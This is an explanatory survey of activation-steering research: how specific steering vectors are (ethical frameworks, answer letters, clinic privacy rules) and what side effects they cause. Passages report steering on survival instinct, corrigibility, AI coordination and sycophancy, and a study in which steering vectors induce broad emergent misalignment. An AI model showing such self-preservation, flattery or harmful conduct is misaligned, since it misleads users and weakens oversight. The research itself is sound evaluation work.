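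The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. Suppose the medical vector cuts leaked diagnoses by 30 percentage points and a random vector cuts them by 2. The medical vector clearly has more effect than a random one, but a vector for general secrecy might cut leaks by 29 points, and then only about one point of the effect would be specific to medicine. Comparison with a random vector can't show this, because a random vector doesn't make the model more secretive.

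### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, replaced the random vector with a vector for a competing framework. The two frameworks were Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, which judges an act only by its effect on people's welfare. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. A model that has adopted one framework should therefore show it in the reasons it gives, even when both frameworks lead to the same decision.

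The researchers used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each model read a set of moral dilemmas, once with an instruction to apply a framework and once with a neutral request for a decision and its reasons. The researchers recorded the activation at the last prompt token in layer 20 and computed vectors from the differences between the two conditions, using the difference of means and two other methods. They then used the vectors to steer the models on held-out dilemmas.

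A larger Qwen model scored every reply for both frameworks. It awarded up to two points each for using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation and basing the conclusion on it, and the researchers divided the total by six. It gave no points for merely naming a framework. Specificity is how much higher replies score for a framework under its own vector than under the rival vector, averaged over the two frameworks.

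Suppose the Kantian score is 0.50 without steering and 0.60 with either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector. If the two vectors also raise the utilitarian score by equal amounts, specificity is zero, even though each vector raises the score it was meant to raise.

Averaging over the two frameworks corrects for one vector being stronger than the other. If the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.12 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.08, the Kantian vector seems to have a specific effect of 0.04 and the utilitarian vector one of −0.04, which correctly average to zero. The correction is only approximate when general ethical reasoning raises one score more than the other.

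Failing to find a difference in a handful of dilemmas would be weak evidence that none exists, so Xu and Sun tested whether the data ruled out a specificity as large as 1/12, or about 0.083. They chose this margin, which is half a point on the six-point scale, before looking at the held-out scores. They used the written instructions as a positive control, because if even those didn't separate the frameworks, the fault could lie in the dilemmas or the judge.

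In the first eight held-out dilemmas, every recipe at both positive strengths fell below the margin in all three models. The researchers then repeated the difference-of-means test at the higher strength on 24 more. These are the results for all 32:

| Model | Separation by naming the framework in the prompt | Specificity of the vectors | Upper bound on the vectors' specificity | Vector pairs giving identical replies |
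|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

Prompting raised the requested framework's score and lowered the other's, while the vectors changed both scores similarly or hardly changed them. In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or fake evidence. OLMo chose the policy every time. With the Kantian instruction, it explained that nobody could will faking evidence as a universal rule, and its answer scored 1 for Kantian reasoning and 0 for utilitarian reasoning. With either vector, it gave almost the same general answer about fairness and due process as it did without steering.

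The identical replies are useful because they match word for word, which leaves no difference for any judge to score. In Llama and OLMo, almost all of them differed from the unsteered reply, so both vectors had changed the output in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered reply, so neither vector had changed the output.

That points to a weakness in the main experiment, because two vectors that have almost no effect will look interchangeable. On the held-out dilemmas, no vector passed the researchers' own test of usefulness for its framework. The highest strength was only a sixth to a half of the average difference that the written instruction made to the activation. Xu and Sun then used the full difference and twice the difference, and the results were less clear-cut. Some pairs in OLMo passed the margin, but only because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the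 Kantian one lowered it further. No pair made from a framework instruction and a neutral one produced more than about a sixth of the separation that prompting did.

### What the two vectors share

Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a separating part d:

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

Here s is half the sum of the Kantian vector v_K and the utilitarian vector v_U, and d is half their difference. For example, let v_K = (√15, 1) and v_U = (√15, −1), each of length 4. Then s = (√15, 0) and d = (0, 1). The separating part, d, has a quarter of each vector's length but only a sixteenth, about 6 per cent, of its squared length. The dot product of the two vectors is 15 − 1 = 14, so their cosine similarity is 14/16, or 0.875.

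For any two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the separating part's share of the length is:

ρ = √((1 − c)/2)

In the three models, the average cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.85 to 0.90. This gives a ρ of 0.22 to 0.28, so the part that separates the two frameworks makes up 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length. With a ρ of 0.25, adding the Kantian vector at a strength of 3 moves the activation 2.9 units in the shared direction and 0.75 units along the separating axis.

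The shared part seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It aligned better with an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than with an unrelated filler paragraph. Vectors for virtue ethics and two contract-based theories also shared it. The shared part of the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine of about 0.7 with it, so it isn't confined to ethics. A vector made by comparing prompts with and without the medical rule could likewise mostly represent that there is a restriction to follow, with little about medicine or consent.

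### Steering with the difference alone

An obvious remedy, discarding s and steering with d at its natural length, produced about a tenth of the separation that prompting did. A random vector as long as the framework vectors produced just as much. The random disruption happened to lower the judge's utilitarian score more than its Kantian score, which counted as a move towards Kant.

Stronger steering along the separating axis worked better, recovering between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect before text quality fell too far. Random vectors of similar length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the natural length, steering recovered just under half of the effect in two models, but with poorer text, and OLMo kept writing until it hit the length limit. The axis carries something specific to the frameworks, but steering along it reproduces less than half of the instruction's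 effect.

Averaging over dilemmas might have blurred the direction, so Xu and Sun tried using each dilemma's own prompted activation instead. The result was no better. They then replaced the last prompt token's activation at every layer with the activation it had under the written instruction. The model then assigned the same probabilities to its first token as it would have with the instruction. But the full replies from the two frameworks' patches differed by at most 2% of the separation that prompting achieved, and were identical in 16 of the 48 comparisons.

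The researchers had decided beforehand that if the patched model recovered at least half of prompting's effect, it would mean the problem was steering only one layer, while a tenth or less would suggest the problem was steering only one position. The second explanation fits how attention works, since every new token can draw on an instruction that stays in the prompt, and the patched model has no instruction there. Something similar may apply to the medical rule, whose exception matters only once the conversation turns to who is asking and who has agreed.

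Steering vectors can sometimes separate rivals. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way, and their cosines were 0.2 to 0.5, so the separating part was 50 to 63 per cent of their length. At twice the natural length, they passed the margin in all three models, with specificities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.28. Written tone instructions achieved 0.69 to 0.95. The contrast suggests an easy first check for any new vector, which is to build its closest rival and measure the cosine between the two.

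The study has limits that matter for applying it to other rules. The models are small by current standards, and nearly all the edits were simple additions, so trained or nonlinear interventions might separate the frameworks. No people scored the replies. Scores from a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, led to the same conclusions about which controls were specific, but its Kantian scores correlated only 0.22 to 0.34 with the first judge's. The judges detected the large effect of prompting but might have missed a subtle difference in the quality of Kantian reasoning.

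### Rule-framed and consequence-framed questions

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports separate directions for the framing of a moral question and for its answer. Each scenario came with a question that either cited a rule ("Given the social rule that…") or asked about "the outcomes and effects on those involved". Half of the scenarios in each group were acceptable and half unacceptable, so a direction for framing couldn't simply be a direction for approval.

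Shi trained linear classifiers on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 720 examples. In Qwen 2.5, the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with framing and 0.03 with the right answer. The answer direction correlated at 0.86 with the right answer and 0.02 with framing. Results were similar in Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

The activation classifier got all 240 test questions right, but so did a method that only counted words, since the test questions used the same templates. On 32 questions with new wording, the classifier got 19 right, compared with 24 for a hand-made list of keywords and 16 expected from guessing. When the question was neutral, the position of an activation along the framing direction also had no relation to whether a model reasoned from rules or consequences.

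Steering with the framing direction moved the model's preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" more than twice as far as random vectors did. It's unclear which way the preference moved, because the paper gives a shift of +2.0 in one place and −1.1 in another for acceptable actions with a rule-framed question, at what appears to be the same layer and strength.

The most suggestive test used ten pairs of questions where the rule and the consequences favour opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of medicine, an elderly patient is first on the waiting list, and a child would gain far more years of life. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from 4 to 7 out of 10 and changed none of the answers to the consequence-framed ones. The direction may therefore affect rule-based judgments in particular, but Shi notes that the model may have been too confident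 in its consequence-framed answers for steering to change them.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi's direction comes from comparing rule-framed with consequence-framed questions, which cancels anything common to both. It therefore resembles the part of Xu and Sun's Kantian vector that separates the frameworks, not the whole vector. Xu and Sun also found a real difference between the frameworks in the activations, which accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of the vectors' squared length, more than 20 times what shuffling the framework labels usually produced. Both studies can be right that models distinguish the two ways of posing a moral problem.

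Another difference is that Shi measured the models' verdicts, while Xu and Sun measured their reasons. Steering along a direction could change a model's answer from yes to no without making it reason like a utilitarian. Shi describes the finding as sensitivity to how a question is posed and does not claim that the models have adopted a moral theory. To find out whether Shi's direction also changes the reasoning, someone would have to steer along it and score the resulting explanations for both kinds of reasoning.

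Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report a method that seems to switch a model between utilitarianism and deontology. They looked for layers in which the same attention heads served both frameworks but passed information to different units, then blocked the path to the units for the unwanted framework. In Llama 2, the model's preference for the word "utilitarianism" over "deontology" rose from 62 to 84 per cent when they blocked deontology, and fell to 20 per cent when they blocked utilitarianism. In Vicuna, blocking deontology had the opposite of the intended effect, lowering the preference from 81 to 61 per cent.

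These figures are each word's share of the two words' combined probability after the opening "From a". If the probability of "utilitarianism" rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and that of "deontology" from 0.1 to 0.2, the utilitarian share stays at two thirds. The measure can therefore miss a push towards both frameworks, which is the effect Xu and Sun found. It also depends only on which framework the model names, whether or not the model then applies it. Still, Yuan and colleagues changed how information flowed through many layers, so Xu and Sun's results for added vectors don't show that Yuan and colleagues' method fails.

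*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) examines how separately models represent ethical frameworks before any steering. The researchers trained classifiers for five frameworks in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. If a model had only one direction for "good" and "bad", a classifier for one framework should work for the others. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, classifiers for deontology transferred partly to questions about virtue, but those for common-sense morality were close to chance on questions about justice, and were confident when they were wrong. These results suggest distinct but overlapping representations, which fits with the large shared part and small separating part. However, the researchers found that their classifiers relied partly on the benchmark's wording.

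### Constitutional principles in court cases

Legal principles are closer to the clinic's rule than ethical theories are, because they come with particular facts. In an informal experiment, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how much each of five principles drove the decision in 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases. The principles were free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. The researcher then gave the facts of the cases to open models and tried to predict the ratings from the models' activations using linear tests.

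The tests beat versions trained on shuffled ratings more than 99 per cent of the time in every instruction-tuned model except a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The signal was strongest in later layers, and the most relevant attention heads drew on words throughout a case, most of which were not obvious keywords such as "speech". This is some evidence that the tests do more than match keywords. But 49 cases is a small sample for activations with thousands of numbers, and the prompt listed all five principles.

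Steering with the same directions gave much less consistent results. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researcher added vectors a tenth as long as the activations. Steering towards a principle brought it into the model's opinion in 11 of 25 cases and made it less prominent in 4. Steering away from a principle removed it in 5 cases and made it more prominent in 7.

In *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion case, steering towards free expression made the model list that principle fifth and add that it wasn't directly relevant. A count of mentions would still record this as a success. Steering away from free expression also made the model mention it. The counts cover only the targeted principle, so a general tendency to discuss more constitutional law would raise them too. A test of whether a direction is specific to privacy would also have to score the other four principles in the same opinions.

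### The content of an answer or its letter

Many researchers build and test steering vectors with multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter, so a vector may capture the letter itself instead of what it means. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*

The researchers used NormBank, a collection of judgments about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When they built the vectors, the letter A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then froze the vectors and changed what the letters meant. For example, consider a vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected", tested when A means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector tracks the meaning, it should make the model favour A over B, but if it tracks the old letters, it should make the model favour C over A.

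The table shows how far steering moved four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, towards the old target letter and towards the target meaning. The figures are changes in log probability, averaged over the models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Move towards the old letter | Move towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
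| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations led to the same prediction and the vectors looked excellent. Under every other arrangement, the old letters mattered more than the meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the options were labeled X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, and it wasn't simply a preference for a certain row on the page.

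Nearly all of the letter effect came from a small part of the vectors. Gao and colleagues found the directions that most affected the model's choice between letters and split each vector into the part along those directions and the rest. The part along those directions had 15.4 per cent of the squared length, or about 39 per cent of the length, and kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. The rest kept 1 per cent. Because a small part of a vector can produce nearly all of its measured effect, the small size of the separating part in the ethical vectors would have been weak evidence without the steering tests.

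The letter effect also depended on where the activation came from. It was almost absent in vectors taken at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared. In a larger test with several sets of letters and row orders, Qwen 2.5's answers followed meaning more than letters. On a different collection of social norms, Social Chemistry 101, the combined results favoured meaning under all five rearrangements.

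A vector can affect free-text answers differently from multiple-choice answers. Gao and colleagues tested Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors in two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector greatly increased the preference for refusing answers in multiple-choice questions but didn't increase refusals in written replies. The sycophancy vector made written replies more flattering but didn't raise the multiple-choice score. Three judge models scored the replies, and their ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. A clinic's chatbot replies to patients and their relatives in free text, so a vector that only improves its multiple-choice answers about privacy is of little use.

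### Testing the medical rule against general secrecy

Published results don't settle whether a privacy direction carries specifically what it is named after or a broader category. Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 along one of their three privacy directions at a time in their own role-play conversations. Leakage fell from 42.5 per cent to 23 per cent with the direction for information type, 18.5 per cent with the one for recipient and 27.5 per cent with the one for the terms of sharing, such as consent. A count of leaks can't show that any of these directions worked through the thing it was named after.

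General secrecy is a serious alternative explanation, because the conversations in which sharing was wrong came from templates about keeping secrets, and a model that had merely become more secretive would pass. In one conversation, a character knows that Alex has an eating disorder, Alex has asked for it to stay private, and a colleague asks at lunch what is going on.

To separate the two, a clinic could write a second rule, "Do not repeat anything that somebody told you in confidence", and build a vector for it with the same method, layer and strength. Unlike the ethical frameworks, these rules often agree, so the test needs conversations in which they don't:

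| Conversation | Medical rule | General secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for Anna's diagnosis, and she hasn't consented | Withhold | Withhold |
| The brother named on Anna's form asks for her results | Sharing allowed | Withhold |
| A colleague asks about the surprise party Ben is secretly planning | Doesn't apply | Withhold |
| A caller asks how insulin works | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

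Privacy tests usually cover the first row, but only the second and third can distinguish between the two rules. A judge should score every reply for both rules, and people should check a sample of the scores. The clinic should also decide in advance what difference between the vectors would be too small to matter.

Putting each written rule in the prompt provides a positive control. If the chatbot gives the brother Anna's results in 90 per cent of conversations with the medical rule and 5 per cent with the secrecy rule, the test can clearly detect the difference between the rules. If the corresponding figures with the medical and secrecy vectors are 30 and 28 per cent, the medical vector is mostly a secrecy vector, even if it always stops the chatbot from giving Anna's results to strangers. Random vectors are also worth including because they show how much of a change comes from disruption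 alone.

The questions should be open-ended and worded differently from the examples used to build the vectors. Otherwise the vector may encode a letter or a phrase, as in the NormBank and framing experiments. If the two vectors are very similar, the clinic can try steering with their difference, but it would have to repeat the whole test, since the difference between the ethical vectors recovered less than half of what prompting did.

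A closer rival than general secrecy is an absolute ban, "Do not reveal a person's medical information". It differs from the clinic's rule only in the words about consent. If vectors for those two rules had a cosine of 0.98, the part that distinguished them would be a tenth of their length and 1 per cent of their squared length. The clinic would be steering almost entirely with the ban, and the model would probably withhold Anna's information from her brother even if she had consented.

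## Costs to capability and to other behaviour

Steering a model can have side effects, which are unintended changes in its abilities or behaviour. Even if a clinic has found a vector that separates the medical rule from general secrecy, the steered chatbot might get a dose wrong, write clumsy Spanish, or start agreeing with whatever a caller believes. Most reported side effects are losses, though a few are improvements.

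### Why one strength is not enough

Because a developer can set a vector's strength to any value, the vector has no single effect and no single cost. It has a trade-off curve, which shows how much damage comes with each amount of target effect as the strength goes up. Here are two invented vectors, with all figures in percentage points:

| Strength | Vector A: target effect | Vector A: damage | Vector B: target effect | Vector B: damage |
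|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 45 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 50 | 35 |

At a strength of 3, A reaches the same 30-point effect as B with less damage. Someone who tested only a strength of 1 would miss this and conclude that B is powerful and harmful while A is weak and safe. If the clinic needs 50 points, only B can reach that, but it would probably do more damage than the clinic would accept.

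*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be educational and accessible", generates contrasting examples, and adjusts the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them. The study applied 14 such requests to two Llama models as they answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and GPT-4o-mini scored that reasoning for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

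| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 8 billion, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8 billion, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 70 billion parameters, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70 billion, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70 billion, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the requested style. On the smaller model, steering towards being concise left accuracy at 61 per cent, while steering towards humour cut it to 32 per cent. Steering towards being educational and accessible, which a clinic might want, cut it to 25 per cent, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Replies without the required answer tag counted as wrong, so not all of the drop reflects lost knowledge.

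These are large losses, but Sprejer and colleagues measured them only at Auto Steer's default strength. They call the trade-off fundamental in places, but testing one strength can't show how accuracy changes with strength, and they accept that a lower strength might have kept more of it. The comparison with prompting is also limited, because prompting didn't reduce the larger model's accuracy but barely changed its behaviour either.

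### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues found that no activation method was more effective than prompting without also having larger side effects. They used SteerScope, a test suite they released in October 2026, to run 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods ranged from plain difference of means to HyperSteer and FLAS, the networks that read a description, and included two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning for comparison. They ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths, so they could measure a whole curve for each.

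SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is the target effect, for which GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 how clearly a reply expresses a concept. Eleven are for side effects:

- relevance to the user's request, and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, and following checkable instructions
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones

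The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The tests that needed fewer resources used 500 concepts, and those that needed more, such as mathematics, used 50.

To get one number for damage, the researchers take the worsening on each of the eleven metrics as a fraction of that metric's range, then average the eleven fractions:

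combined side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

Suppose there are just three metrics. Relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, a loss of 0.2. Accuracy on knowledge questions falls from 70 to 65 per cent, a loss of 0.05. Refusals of harmless requests drop from 10 to 6 per cent, which is an improvement and counts as −0.04. The average loss is 0.07.

The strongest activation method was the version of PSR that steers at every layer. At the strength that gave its best balance of concept, relevance and fluency, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. The eleven side-effect metrics worsened by an average of 11 per cent of their ranges on the smaller model and 12 per cent on the larger one.

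An average of such different metrics depends on how they are weighted, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both effect and side effects under each set. When the weights were drawn evenly from all the possibilities, prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8 per cent of draws on both models. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, it was unbeaten in 89 per cent of draws on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find a vector that does better than a prompt.

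PSR at every layer expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt did, so a developer who needs more effect than a prompt can deliver may still accept the extra damage. Prompting's advantage also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. It holds for the main baseline, a careful instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. A cruder prompt told the model to include the concept even if the result made no sense. On 50 concepts in the larger model, the crude prompt raised concept expression by 1.45 points and lowered relevance by 0.51 points. PSR raised concept expression by 1.41 points and lowered relevance by only 0.20 points, though it lost some fluency and the crude prompt did not.

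PSR's advantage in strength also depends on having enough labelled examples. With all 144 examples per concept, PSR raised the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency above the unsteered model's by more than prompting did (0.95 against 0.84 on the smaller model). In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, prompting raised the score more, by 0.79 against 0.63 for PSR. A clinic writing its own examples of disclosure and consent is more likely to have 24 than 144.

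All the methods that steer at a single layer used layer 20, which is three quarters of the way up the smaller model but only halfway up the larger one. The best layer varies by model and behaviour, so some vectors might have done better at another layer.

### The same vectors in other languages

The researchers chose each method's strength using English requests, then gave the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes from the unsteered model in the same language, on scales from 0 to 2, for 50 concepts in the smaller Gemma model.

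| Method | Concept gain: English → others | Relevance lost: English → others | Fluency lost: English → others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| PSR, every layer | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
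| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

For most methods, the concept was just as strong in the other languages. The main exception was FLAS, which lost more than half of its target effect. Of the 13 methods with a clear enough effect to compare, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 lost more relevance to the request outside English and 9 lost more fluency. Results were better with the larger model, but the relevance lost with difference of means still rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

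If a clinic tested its vector in English and then checked only for leaks in Spanish, it would find no problem, because the vector would still suppress disclosure. The clinic would miss the harm to the quality of everything else the chatbot wrote.

All of these targets are concepts for a reply to mention, not full rules, and this particularly affects the relevance figures. The prompts and training examples require the concept even where it doesn't fit, so doing the task well means losing some relevance. But most people who write to a clinic want opening hours or an explanation of their tablets, and the medical rule gives the chatbot no reason to answer them differently. Any loss of relevance in those replies would be pure damage, and a clinic can't estimate it from SteerScope's figures.

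### Setting a budget for damage

A developer can also decide in advance how much damage is acceptable and look for the strongest effect within that limit. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for difference-of-means vectors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj tested 56 combinations by steering each model towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

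For each behaviour, Raj first used one set of questions to pick the layer where the vector had the most effect. He then tried strengths from −2 to 2 and measured accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. A strength was acceptable if the upper end of the confidence interval for the accuracy loss, on the worst of the three benchmarks, was within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He chose the acceptable strength with the largest effect, or left the model unsteered if none was useful. He then tested the chosen setting, unchanged, on new behaviour questions and new benchmark questions.

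| Loss allowed | Settings that steer at all, out of 56 | Settings that passed both new tests | Share of steered settings that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The percentages overstate the results under the strictest limit, 1 point, because they exclude the 32 combinations for which Raj found no usable strength. Of all 56 combinations, only 9 produced a vector that worked within that limit.

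The steering effects were stable, averaging 12.5 percentage points on the questions Raj used for tuning and 12.4 on new ones. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 steered settings kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the limit on capability.

Some of those failures may be due more to the small size of the tests than to the vectors. Suppose a vector changes 5 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for better and half for worse. The true loss is zero, but the confidence interval reaches about 1.1 points below zero, so the vector usually fails a 1-point limit. Raj acknowledges this problem. A clinic that sets a very small limit needs a very large test to show that a vector meets it.

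Raj also ran three kinds of control on the 109 different settings he had found, to test whether any vector of similar size would have the same effect. Random vectors had the same length as the real one. Shuffled vectors came from the same examples, but with the labels swapped at random in about half of the pairs. The most demanding controls were random vectors scaled to disturb the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three kinds changed the target behaviour by less than half a percentage point on average. The shuffled vectors came closest to matching the real vector in individual cases, but the real vector clearly outperformed its shuffled versions in 72.5 per cent of settings. The real vectors therefore contain some information about their targets, but they may not be specific to those targets, because Raj built no control for a similar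 behaviour.

### Losses outside the budget

Raj chose the settings under the 3-point limit, which covered only three benchmarks, and then tried them on tests that had played no part in the selection. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6 per cent on ordinary Wikipedia text.

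The arithmetic result is less certain than it looks. Raj used only 64 problems, so a single wrong answer lowers the score by 1.6 points, and in 42 of the 56 conditions the confidence interval for the loss included zero. Every condition also used the same 64 problems, so the average is weaker evidence than 56 separate experiments would provide. Still, an average loss of ten points under a nominal limit of three is a serious concern for a chatbot that may have to work out how many tablets to take in a day. A clinic would have to add dose calculations to its own list of protected tests.

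The steering effects also shrank or vanished in other settings. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The vectors shifted answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but those that had clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other. Hallucination vectors shifted answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 cases on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

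Free text was harder. All the effects so far came from choosing between two answers. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model that didn't know which replies came from steered models scored them from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
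| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed in free text as it had in multiple choice. The vector that made refusing answers more likely in multiple choice slightly reduced refusals in free text, in line with what Gao and colleagues found for a published refusal vector. Hallucination increased whether Raj steered towards or away from it, perhaps because steering itself made the models less accurate. Llama 3.1 failed to stop writing in 7 of 24 replies when steered away from refusal and in 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj left these prompts out of the scoring, so the table omits some of the worst damage. He didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings.

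### Changes in other safety behaviour

Tests of knowledge or arithmetic can't detect that a chatbot has become more flattering. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes. They used five methods to steer three models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They then measured every other behaviour in a collection of 18 datasets, which also covered social conduct, honesty, moral and political judgment, and reasoning.

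*SteeringSafety* summarises the unintended changes by squaring each one, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If steering makes a model 10 points less biased and 10 points more sycophantic, this measure gives 10, whereas SteerScope's average gives zero because the changes cancel. A clinic that wants its chatbot to stay otherwise the same should prefer the *SteeringSafety* measure, since it counts unplanned improvements as changes too.

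Social conduct, including sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations, changed most, followed by moral and political judgment. The direction of these changes was often impossible to predict from the behaviour being targeted. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right, by around a quarter in the most extreme cases. Removing refusals made some models more biased and left others almost unchanged.

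Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, which seems to conflict with the losses in the other studies. This is probably because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions, which removed the strong pushes that do the most harm. Without this filter, the unintended changes often more than doubled. They also tested reasoning mainly with multiple-choice questions, while Raj's arithmetic problems required a written solution, in which one bad step can make the answer wrong.

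Their experiments don't include the kind of change the medical rule requires. They left out steering towards refusal because in earlier work it had made models refuse everything. So there is no comparable measurement of how a model's honesty or flattery changes when a vector makes it withhold more.

Steering can also spread harm beyond the task a vector came from. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues produced the same effect with steering vectors in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They subtracted a normal model's activations from those of a copy fine-tuned on insecure code and added the difference to the normal model. The normal model then gave harmful answers to many kinds of requests unrelated to code. Vectors from three other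 narrow sets of bad examples, including bad medical advice, had a similar effect.

The researchers had deliberately trained the models behind those vectors on bad material, so the result doesn't imply that a privacy vector would make a chatbot malicious. It does show that a vector made from narrow examples can have broad effects. The study also shows why measuring only the rate of harmful answers can mislead. As the vector's strength increased, that rate rose and then fell, because the text became incoherent at high strengths and incoherent answers didn't count as harmful. Someone who tested only a high strength might have thought the vector fairly safe.

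### Why side effects happen

One explanation is that concepts are entangled, so moving a model along one direction also moves it along others. Suppose refusal has the direction (1, 0) and flattery has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding two units of refusal changes the activation by (2, 0), whose dot product with the flattery direction is 1.2, so the model also becomes more flattering. Siu and colleagues suggest that this happens because models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which is known as superposition, but they did not test this hypothesis.

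If entanglement is the cause, reversing the vector should reverse the side effect, and small pushes should have small side effects in a consistent direction. SteerScope reports some evidence of this. On the smaller Gemma model, some weak vectors improved accuracy on MMLU, and when Yang and colleagues reversed them, the gains disappeared or became losses. Disturbance alone should lower accuracy in both directions.

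Raj tested the idea more broadly by steering towards each of his seven behaviours and measuring the other six, at seven depths in all four models. The cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors had a correlation of 0.29 with the change that steering towards one caused in the other. When he ignored the signs, the correlation was only 0.04. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) similarly reports that the size of a side effect depends mostly on the behaviour that changes, while its direction depends on the pair. A clinic could therefore compare its medical vector with one for sycophancy and get a weak hint about whether flattery will increase or decrease, but it would have to steer the model to find out by how much.

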